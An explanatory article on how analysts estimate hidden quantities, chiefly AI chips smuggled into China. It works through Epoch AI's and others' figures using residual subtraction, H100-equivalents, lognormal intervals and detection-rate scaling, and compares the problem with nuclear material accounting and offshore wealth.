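# Estimating concealed stocks by combining partial estimates and cross-checking sources

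## What a concealed stock is and how it is measured

A concealed stock is a quantity that exists at a given date and whose holder has a reason to hide its size. One example is the stock of banned AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, inside China at the end of 2025. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022 on national-security grounds. Smugglers have brought them in anyway. The number of chips they have brought in affects how large a model a Chinese company can train and helps show whether the controls work, but nobody outside the trade knows it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

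Undeclared data centres and the undisclosed computing used for a model raise the same difficulty. No single source measures such a quantity, so analysts derive several partial estimates, each from one kind of evidence, check them against evidence they have not already used, and combine them.

American officials can't simply count the chips in China, because they have no right to inspect data centres there. Even where the seller can send people in, a count may not settle how many chips there are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000, or 50,000 fewer. Two of the eight data-centre operators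 that Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any, and the number is still disputed.

An estimator also has to decide which chips belong to the stock. Whether a chip is banned depends on the date. Chinese buyers could legally order Nvidia's H800 until October 2023 and its H20, a chip weakened to satisfy the export rules, until April 2025. In December 2025 Washington began to allow some sales of the H200, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered under licence, so one building may hold both legal and smuggled H200s. Chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries are generally legal. Export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the fund manager Stephen Wu says in The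 Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling figure, but an estimate of how much computing Chinese developers can use would have to include them.

### Stocks, flows and dates

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount per period. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

stock at the end = stock at the start + additions − losses

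For smuggled chips, the additions are chips that cross the border. The losses are chips that burn out, that police seize or that owners re-export. Epoch AI's median estimates of additions are 159,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity, defined below) for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025.

Published estimates mostly ignore losses. Epoch AI says chips probably last three to six years, but does not model retirements in its data on worldwide chip sales. The newsletter ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its count of all the computing available to China either. Strictly speaking, the stocks these analysts publish are running totals of arrivals. Ignoring losses probably makes little difference to estimates for the end of 2025, because the stock is so new. If a fifth of the 2024 arrivals had failed by then, the smuggled total would fall by about 32,000, or 5%. The error will grow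 each year.

An estimate of a stock that grows this fast needs an exact date, because at 480,000 a year, an error of three months changes the total by 120,000. Even official announcements can be unclear about dates. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had to guess whether that meant delivered or running, and whether the figure was for 31 December or for the day of the announcement, five weeks later. It suggested an error of perhaps 10% from this ambiguity alone.

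### Hidden quantities and bounds

Amazon had only left its Trainium2 figure unpublished, so the figure is an unreported quantity. An unreported quantity leaves evidence that the holder has not tried to falsify. Satellite images show the real buildings, suppliers' accounts record real sales, and the holder may one day publish the figure.

An estimate can be poor even when nobody has falsified the traces it is based on. Before Amazon's announcement, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that two sites Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which set a lower bound on the total. Several signs suggested that these sites held around half of all Trainium2 chips, so the paper gave a plausible range of 2 to 3 million for the total and a best guess of 2.5 million. The true total was about 1.4 million, so the lower bound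 was correct, but the best guess was about 1.8 times the true total.

A smuggler tampers with evidence as well as withholding information. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers and using a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from real ones. An inspector who counts the dummies as real gets a number that is wrong in the direction the smuggler chose, and more effort with the same method would not correct it.

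If stated assumptions hold, an upper bound is a value the stock cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a value it cannot fall below. The Super Micro case provides both. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing two sums in the indictment: the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that an intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025, and the roughly $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If the prosecutors' facts are right, the smuggled value in this case is between $510 million and $2.5 billion, but neither figure is a best guess of that value.

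Totals of detected cases are harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that C4ADS, an American non-profit, counts only chips named explicitly in trade and procurement records. C4ADS's total, some $15 million worth in its September 2026 report, is therefore a floor if it read the records correctly. Epoch AI's tally of public allegations comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calls "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Some of the accused may be innocent and some chips may never have reached China, but the tally also misses shipments that never came to light.

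### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count of them means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the usual solution, which is to measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). This is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. "Dense" means that the rating excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit arithmetic because major laboratories now use it widely to train and run models.

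The conversions below follow from the counts and capacities in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 670,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 320,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 300,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 130,000 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 40,000 |

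Because of these ratios, ranking by number of chips and ranking by capacity can give opposite orders. ChinaTalk puts China's purchases at about 1.5 million H20s and 650,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. There are more than twice as many H20s, but they provide 224,000 H100e of capacity, compared with 499,000 for the 910Cs.

The same thing can happen with two readings of a single estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives its estimate in electric power, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 2.14 million chips if all of them are H200s, rated at 700 watts, or 1.5 million if all are B200s, rated at 1,000. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so the H200 reading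 comes to 2.14 million H100e. The B200 reading comes to 3.75 million, which is far more capacity from fewer chips. Both figures halve if SemiAnalysis meant the power draw of whole data centres, which Epoch AI puts at roughly twice the rating of the chips inside. The range is then about 1.1 to 3.75 million H100e, for a date almost a year later than that of Epoch AI's estimate. It is hard to say whether SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree at all until someone establishes what the 1.5 gigawatts measures.

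H100e has limits as a measure. It is based on chips' specifications on paper, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips live up to theirs. Published ratings for the 910B alone vary by a factor of 1.4. The number format also matters a little, since the think tank IFP notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, have a large advantage in 4-bit arithmetic.

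The most serious omission from H100e is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. A chip running a language model reads the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Nvidia's H20 has relatively little computing power but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models, although it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 in H100e. A figure in H100e is therefore a better guide to how much training a stock of chips could support than to how many users it could serve.

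### Intervals and simulation

A 90% interval is the range within which the estimator puts the true value with 90% probability. It usually leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves a 5% chance that the true number is higher than 1.6 million, so that figure is not a strict upper bound, although Epoch AI at one point calls it the "upper bound".

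That interval extends 370,000 below the median and 940,000 above it, but it is nearly even in ratios, since the low end is the median divided by 2.3 and the high end is the median times 2.4. This pattern is typical of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A value below half the median is then as likely as one above double the median. The lognormal suits concealed stocks because they cannot fall below zero and analysts usually estimate them by multiplying several uncertain factors. Its long right tail also pulls the mean above the median.

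To estimate the market for smuggled chips in China in 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors (a 90% interval) and between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor per year (a 95% interval). It follows earlier work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Multiplying the two low ends gives about 7,800 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. That range is far too wide because, if the two inputs are unrelated, there is only about a 1 in 800 chance that both fall below their low ends.

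In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a number of vendors at random from the first distribution and an average volume from the second, then multiplies them. One draw might be 60 vendors at 900 chips each, for a total of 54,000 chips. The next might be 110 vendors at 5,000 each, for a total of 550,000. After many thousands of draws (ChinaTalk used 200,000 for its smuggling estimate), the analyst sorts the results and finds the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

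With two lognormal inputs one can check the answer by hand. The median of each is the square root of low times high: 75.5 vendors and 1,565 chips. The spread σ of each, on the logarithmic scale, is ln(high/low) divided by 3.29 for a 90% interval or by 3.92 for a 95% one, which gives 0.42 and 1.04. Medians multiply and spreads add as squares, so

median = 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

σ = √(0.42² + 1.04²) ≈ 1.12

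90% interval = 118,000 ÷ 6.3 to 118,000 × 6.3 ≈ 19,000 to 746,000

The mean, which is the median times e^(σ²/2), is about 221,000, nearly double the median. The toy version's result is not far from Grunewald and Fist's published estimate of 140,000 chips, which had an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much each vendor sells, so knowing the number of vendors exactly would narrow the interval only to 21,000 to 653,000.

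Adding the medians and range ends of skewed estimates does not generally give the median and range of their total. ChinaTalk's total for smuggling through 2025 is 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. These figures equal the sums of its median, low end and high end for 2025 and those of CNAS for 2024. Adding the ends is right only if the errors in the two years always rise and fall together. Epoch AI also summed the two years, measured in chips. Its published total has a median of 378,000 and a range of 191,000 to about 1 million, while adding the yearly medians and ends would have given a lower median of 352,000 and a wider range of 140,000 to 1.16 million.

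### Ways to a partial estimate

An analyst can make a partial estimate in five ways, each with different weaknesses. Subtraction takes the chips whose location is known away from all the chips produced. The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so small percentage errors matter. A 5% error in a world total of 20 million H100e is 1 million, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Scaling up divides the detected quantity by the detection rate, the share of the concealed quantity that has been detected, which is usually little better than a guess. Sampling infers the size of a population from the serial numbers on captured items or from the overlap between incomplete lists, and it fails when some items are much less likely to turn up than others. Inference from use estimates the stock from what it does, such as the models it trains or the electricity it draws. This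 requires assumptions about efficiency, and the analyst cannot easily tell a smuggled chip from one rented abroad. Search means looking for the chips directly, and it misses any that the searcher cannot see. In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 banned B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava identified them through a monitoring program that outsiders can often reach, sometimes without a password, but could not say where the chips physically were. It would presumably have missed chips whose operators had blocked outside access to that program.

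## Subtracting what is accounted for from what was produced

Blocking outside access to a monitoring program may hide chips from a search like Lava's, but their sale still shows up in Nvidia's revenue. An analyst can work from that end, subtracting the chips whose owners are known from everything the chipmakers have sold. What is left is the residual:

residual = opening stock + production − losses − known holdings

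The opening stock is whatever existed when the count began, and leaving it out can produce odd results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data gives an example. Growth rates in the 2025 annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, imply that it made about 25,000 chips in 2024 but sold about 39,000. Epoch AI attributes the other 14,000 to cheap chips for small devices. But if both totals cover all of Cambricon's products, at least that many chips must have come from earlier years' stock. Epoch AI starts its worldwide count in 2022, which in effect sets the opening stock at zero. This seems reasonable, because earlier sales were small by today's standards and many of those chips are near the end of their lives.

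The residual includes any hidden stock, the chips of honest owners whom nobody has listed, and the combined error of every other number in the equation.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, but it does publish its revenue from them. Epoch AI estimates unit sales by splitting each quarter's revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and dividing each model's share by its estimated price.

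A rough version for one year shows how this works. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products, and Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware. The H100 and its close relative the H200 brought in about 80%, at an average price of somewhere between $25,000 and $32,000. So

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ≈ $79 billion

$79 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

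Epoch AI's full model gives about 2.7 million chips for the calendar year 2024. The least certain input is the price per chip. Dividing the same revenue by $25,000 gives 3.2 million chips, and dividing it by $32,000 gives 2.5 million. The difference of 700,000 chips, from one uncertain price in one year, is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

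Other chipmakers require different methods. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, then estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying Broadcom's probable profit margin of around 60%. For Huawei, it mostly combines other analysts' published estimates.

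Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on the results. In late 2025 he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. This is decent agreement for a model built on revenue and press reports, but at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the model's total is about 850,000 H100e below Huang's.

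Huang's Hopper figure is also no longer a fully independent cross-check, because Epoch AI has since used it to set the price assumptions in its model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data reports that a bug found in January 2026 had made Nvidia's prices too high in the model. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. That was probably the right decision, but the agreement between the model and the disclosure is now weaker evidence that the model is right.

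### From chips to owners

In April 2026 Epoch AI added a second ledger, which assigns the chips to owners. Some chips are easy to assign. Through 2025 Google kept all its TPUs and Amazon kept all its Trainium chips, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese buyers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many companies, often through intermediaries.

Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers, or hyperscalers, account for around half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data explains how Epoch AI divides this half among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI starts with analysts' estimates for 2024 and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's later statements and the companies' own capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue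 in 2024. If that share had stayed the same, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capital spending on Nvidia products in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, publishes the electrical capacity of its data centres. The capacity it added in 2024 works out at 1,472 watts per chip, including the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI used this figure, with higher ones for Blackwell chips, to estimate from CoreWeave's later growth in megawatts how many chips it had added. It then calculated that those chips should have earned $4.9 billion in rent in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion, which supports the estimate because Epoch AI had not used revenue to make it.

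Everything else goes into a category called "Other", which holds about a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners as dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Most of the smuggled chips are probably in "Other" too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia did not attribute diverted chips to its largest customers, because the smuggling seems to have run mainly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

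### A small difference between large totals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the owners ledger to examine how well states could enforce a treaty limiting AI. It puts the world total at 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million have been traced to a named company, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

They call these units "chips", but the numbers only make sense as H100e. They attribute 1.12 million of the 4.5 million to China, even though Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s alone, by ChinaTalk's count. Measured in H100e, the 1.12 million almost exactly matches the sum of Epoch AI's estimates of 400,000 for legally bought Nvidia chips and 710,000 for Huawei chips.

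How accurate is the 4.5 million? Suppose that each of the two totals has a standard error of 5%. (This is an illustration and not Epoch AI's own figure.) The standard errors are then 1.01 million and 0.785 million, and if the two errors are unrelated,

standard error of the residual = √(1.01² + 0.785²) ≈ 1.3 million

A 5% error in the totals has become a 28% error in the difference. The 90% interval runs from about 2.4 million to 6.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, is about half a standard error, so on these assumptions the residual would look much the same whether smugglers had moved that many chips or none.

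The 5% may be too low. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 25%. Those intervals are for particular chips and periods, and some of the errors will cancel when Epoch AI adds up the estimates.

On the other hand, the assumption that the two errors are unrelated is too pessimistic. Epoch AI puts Google's TPUs at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e, a range twice as wide as the median smuggling estimate is large. But whatever the true number is, Google owns all of them. An error in the TPU count goes into both totals and vanishes when one is subtracted from the other. The same is true of Epoch AI's early overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Correcting it took about 730,000 H100e off the total and had no effect on the residual. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the two errors,

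standard error = √(1.01² + 0.785² − 2ρ × 1.01 × 0.785)

With ρ at 0.9, this comes to about 460,000 H100e, and with ρ at 1 it is only 225,000.

Errors in how the ledger divides Nvidia's chips among owners do not cancel in this way. If the 3.36 million H100e that belong to neither a named company nor China are about a quarter of Nvidia's total, as Epoch AI's description suggests, the total is around 13 million. Each percentage point is then about 130,000 H100e, so moving five points from the hyperscalers to "Other" would add as much as the median estimate for smuggling. An error of that size is possible because Nvidia's statements are ambiguous. In several quarters it said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes this excludes Meta, which has no cloud business, and so estimates the five hyperscalers' share at about 60%. If the figure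 includes Meta, their share is about 50%.

### The April 2026 correction

Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) on 6 April and announced a correction nine days later. According to its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" and so counted them twice. This inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e.

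That was about 5% of the total and one and a half times the median estimate of smuggled chips. Anyone who had used the residual to look for smuggling in those nine days would have found a million H100e that did not exist. The corrected ledger agrees with the separate sales ledger, which is a useful test because the owners' chips have to add up to the chips sold. But it only catches mistakes that change the total. If Epoch AI had counted some of Oracle's chips under "Other", the two ledgers would still have agreed.

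The problem will probably get worse as the industry grows. The 20.2 million is roughly the total for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales in 2026 follow that trend from the roughly 10 million H100e sold in 2025, the total will reach about 45 million by the end of the year. The standard error in the example would then be almost 3 million, and smuggling would be harder to detect unless it had grown as fast as the legal market.

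### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with the same arithmetic for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors verify these accounts with measurements on site. For each plant and each accounting period, the IAEA calculates a residual that it calls "material unaccounted for":

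material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − measured closing inventory

The residual would be zero if measurements were perfect and operators honest, but it almost never is. Some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, some leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and every weighing and laboratory analysis has some error. The residual can be negative, as though the plant had gained material. When the US Department of Energy published a history of its plutonium stock in 1996, its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find, out of about 111 tonnes acquired over fifty years. A residual does not show that anyone has hidden material, which later mattered a great deal in the case of Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons material.

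Inspectors therefore compare the residual with its standard error, σ, calculated from the known measurement errors. If they raise an alarm whenever the residual exceeds 1.65σ, a plant with no diversion will trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. At that threshold, they have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if the amount taken is at least 3.3σ.

Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. With an error of 1% on an annual balance, a conventional figure for this kind of plant, σ is 80 kilograms and the smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect is about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. To help deal with this, inspectors close the accounts more often and also use cameras and seals, which do not depend on how accurately anyone can weigh plutonium.

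By the same standard, analysts using a chip ledger with a σ of 1.3 million H100e could reliably detect only a diversion of more than 4 million. That assumes they already know how many chips the unlisted honest owners have. Much of the ledger's "known holdings" consists of estimates of who bought what, whereas a nuclear plant's closing inventory is measured.

### Offshore wealth

The economist Gabriel Zucman applied the method to money in *The Missing Wealth of Nations* (2013). A share or bond that someone holds abroad is an asset for the holder's country and a liability for the issuer's. The two totals would match worldwide if every country kept complete records, but recorded liabilities are larger than recorded assets.

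A French resident might use a Swiss bank account to hold shares in a Luxembourg investment fund. Luxembourg records a liability to a foreigner. Switzerland records no asset, because the owner isn't Swiss. France should record one, but its statisticians don't know that the account exists. Zucman added up such gaps and used Swiss data on foreigners' accounts to estimate that households held about 8% of their financial wealth in tax havens, or $5.9 trillion in 2008. He estimated that about three quarters of this was missing from the statistics.

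This works because the person hiding the money does not control both sets of books. The fund in Luxembourg has no particular reason to understate the shares it has issued, much as Nvidia has no reason to understate its revenue. But Zucman could not treat the whole mismatch as hidden household wealth, because some countries did not report their foreign holdings and he had to estimate those first. The mismatch also leaves out assets that never appear as liabilities in the statistics, such as houses and paintings, so on its own it misses part of what people hide abroad.

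### When the residual is an upper bound

A residual that is useless as an estimate of smuggling may still set an upper limit on it, even if honest owners hold most of the remaining chips. The limit is valid if the figure for production is not too low and the figures for losses and known holdings are not too high.

AI chips suit this approach because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. It is therefore very hard to hide that a chip was made, even if a smuggler hides the chip itself after the sale.

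It is easier to hide how much a known factory makes. Huawei prefers not to disclose its production, so the figure is itself an estimate. For 2025, estimates range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 AI chips to the roughly 800,000 that Epoch AI uses, though Epoch AI suggests that the lower number may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller chipmakers, which it thinks have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. An upper bound on all hidden AI computing would have to include that share, which could be around 2 million H100e.

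Nuclear accounting has also missed undeclared production. Baker notes that the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors could balance the accounts of every declared plant without learning that others existed.

False reports of losses would also make the residual too low to serve as an upper bound. If a company reports that 10,000 working chips have burnt out and then sells them to a smuggler, an analyst who believes the report will subtract them, and the residual will be 10,000 too low. Epoch AI avoids this by not subtracting any losses, which makes its totals slightly too high but is acceptable for an upper bound. Overstated holdings are harder to avoid. If a company used dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case, an analyst would still count the missing chips among the declared owner's holdings.

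The size of the bound also depends on what counts as "accounted for". These are the possibilities for the 20.2 million H100e:

| Chips that count as accounted for | Residual, million H100e |
|---|---|
| Those in data centres that Epoch AI has located | 17.2 |
| Those traced to a named company | 4.5 |
| Those traced to a named company or attributed to China | 3.4 |
| Those that Koopmanschap and Barten expect could be traced with more work | about 1 |

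Koopmanschap and Barten use the last of these as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster of chips. They say that much of the 4.5 million could "likely" be traced, which would leave "on the order of a million", but they do not derive this figure by subtraction. After subtracting China's 1.12 million, reaching it would still require identifying the owners of another 2.4 million H100e. That may well be possible, given how many smaller cloud companies there are, but nobody has yet published a list of these owners.

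Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. A company could buy chips openly and then put some of them in a secret data centre. For a treaty inspector looking for such sites, the bound on concealed chips is closer to 17 million than to 1 million, unless inspectors can check the owners' declared sites.

For smuggling into China, the 3.4 million is the more relevant starting point because it excludes chips that Chinese companies obtained legally. Allowing for the illustrative 5% errors, assumed to be independent, an upper limit with only a 5% chance of being too low would be about 5.5 million H100e. That is more than three times the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, but it still rules out some claims, such as that the smuggled stock is as large as everything the American hyperscalers own. To lower this limit, analysts would have to identify the smaller cloud companies' chips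 one company at a time, or chipmakers would have to record where each chip goes when it leaves the factory.

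## Scaling up from detected cases

Chipmakers do not record where every chip ends up, but prosecutors and journalists have traced some of the chips that smugglers took to China. An analyst can add these cases together and then scale up the total to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

stock = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …) × a ÷ d

Here q is the reported size of a case, p is the share of it that probably reached China, a is a general allowance for false or exaggerated reports, and d is the detection rate. If the cases total 1,000 chips after these adjustments and represent a quarter of all smuggling, the estimate is 4,000 chips.

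People can debate the discounts case by case, using documents and witnesses. Reading the cases more carefully does not help much in estimating the detection rate, because that rate depends on the smuggling that left no record.

Epoch AI used this formula for half of the smuggling model it published in April 2026. It calls this half the diversion side because the cases show chips leaving the legal supply chain. The other half, the resale side, starts from the dealers who sell banned chips in China. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so both halves estimate the same total.

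### The detected cases

Epoch AI's list covers allegations from 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| A broker known as "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| A broker known as "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
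| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Three smaller cases | 466 | 147 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on how one interprets those two cases.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the intermediary, a company in Southeast Asia, posed as the end user of the servers and allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The $510 million mentioned earlier covers only a few weeks. Prosecutors say that the company had no room for most of what it bought, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants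 ended up in China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the full $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

The charges were unproven when Epoch AI published its model. Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke its rules, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

Converting $2.5 billion into H100e requires another guess. Epoch AI assumes about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100e and each of the others as 1, the total is about 140,000 H100e. If all 80,000 had been H100s or H200s, the total would be only 80,000 H100e.

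The Megaspeed figure is the disputed gap in Nvidia's audit described earlier. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed. Epoch AI treats this as weaker evidence than an indictment and assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China.

Epoch AI leaves out smuggling attempts that it knows failed, because seized chips never join the stock. The same rule would exclude the seizures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Malaysian officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, and they suspect one network was behind both shipments. With the usual eight chips in each server, this is about 800 chips. Researchers could use seizures to estimate how much smugglers try to move, but they would need to know what share of shipments customs officers stop.

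### Reworking the diversion estimate

One can approximate Epoch AI's calculation by taking the middle of each range:

Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

All other cases: ≈ 30,000

Total after case discounts: ≈ 190,000 H100e

Epoch AI also assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%, and its median detection rate is about 25%. So

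190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's median for the diversion side is about 530,000. The hand calculation counts the ten smaller cases in full, whereas Epoch AI discounts each case, which may explain some of the difference.

Changing only the detection rate gives these results:

| Detection rate | Estimate, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

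Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the estimate eightfold, which produces a range nearly as wide even if the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures and the journalists' reports are all accurate.

The detection rate also accounts for most of the spread on the logarithmic scale. A detection rate of 10% to 80% has a σ of ln(8)/3.29, or about 0.63. Reporting accuracy has a σ of about 0.13, and the two big cases contribute about 0.20 if every value in their ranges is equally likely. Since spreads add as squares, the detection rate contributes 0.40 of the total variance of 0.46, or 87%. If the rate were known to be exactly 25%, the interval in the hand calculation would shrink to about 410,000 to 900,000.

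The remaining disagreement would mostly be about Megaspeed. The estimate falls to 435,000 H100e if none of its missing chips went to China and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. The case accounts for at most 111,000 H100e, but the formula multiplies any change in that amount by 0.8/0.25, or 3.2.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI gives two versions of its range. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a note has 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note's figures are consistent with each other, because a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of √(0.10 × 0.60), or 24.5%. An upper bound of 80% would give a median of 28%, which suggests that the model uses the range in the note.

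The width of the result suggests the opposite. The top of Epoch AI's diversion interval is 8.9 times the bottom, which is closer to the hand calculation's ratio with the 80% figure (9.2) than with the 60% figure (7.1). It is therefore unclear which range Epoch AI used. The choice affects how small the smuggled stock could be, since the low end is about a third higher with the 60% figure.

Neither range comes from data on chip smuggling. Epoch AI says its choice was influenced by evidence on tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 33%. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because they involve financial deception. It also argues that detecting a crime is easier than intercepting the goods, since catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments. The Supermicro case supports this, because one investigation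 exposed orders from two years.

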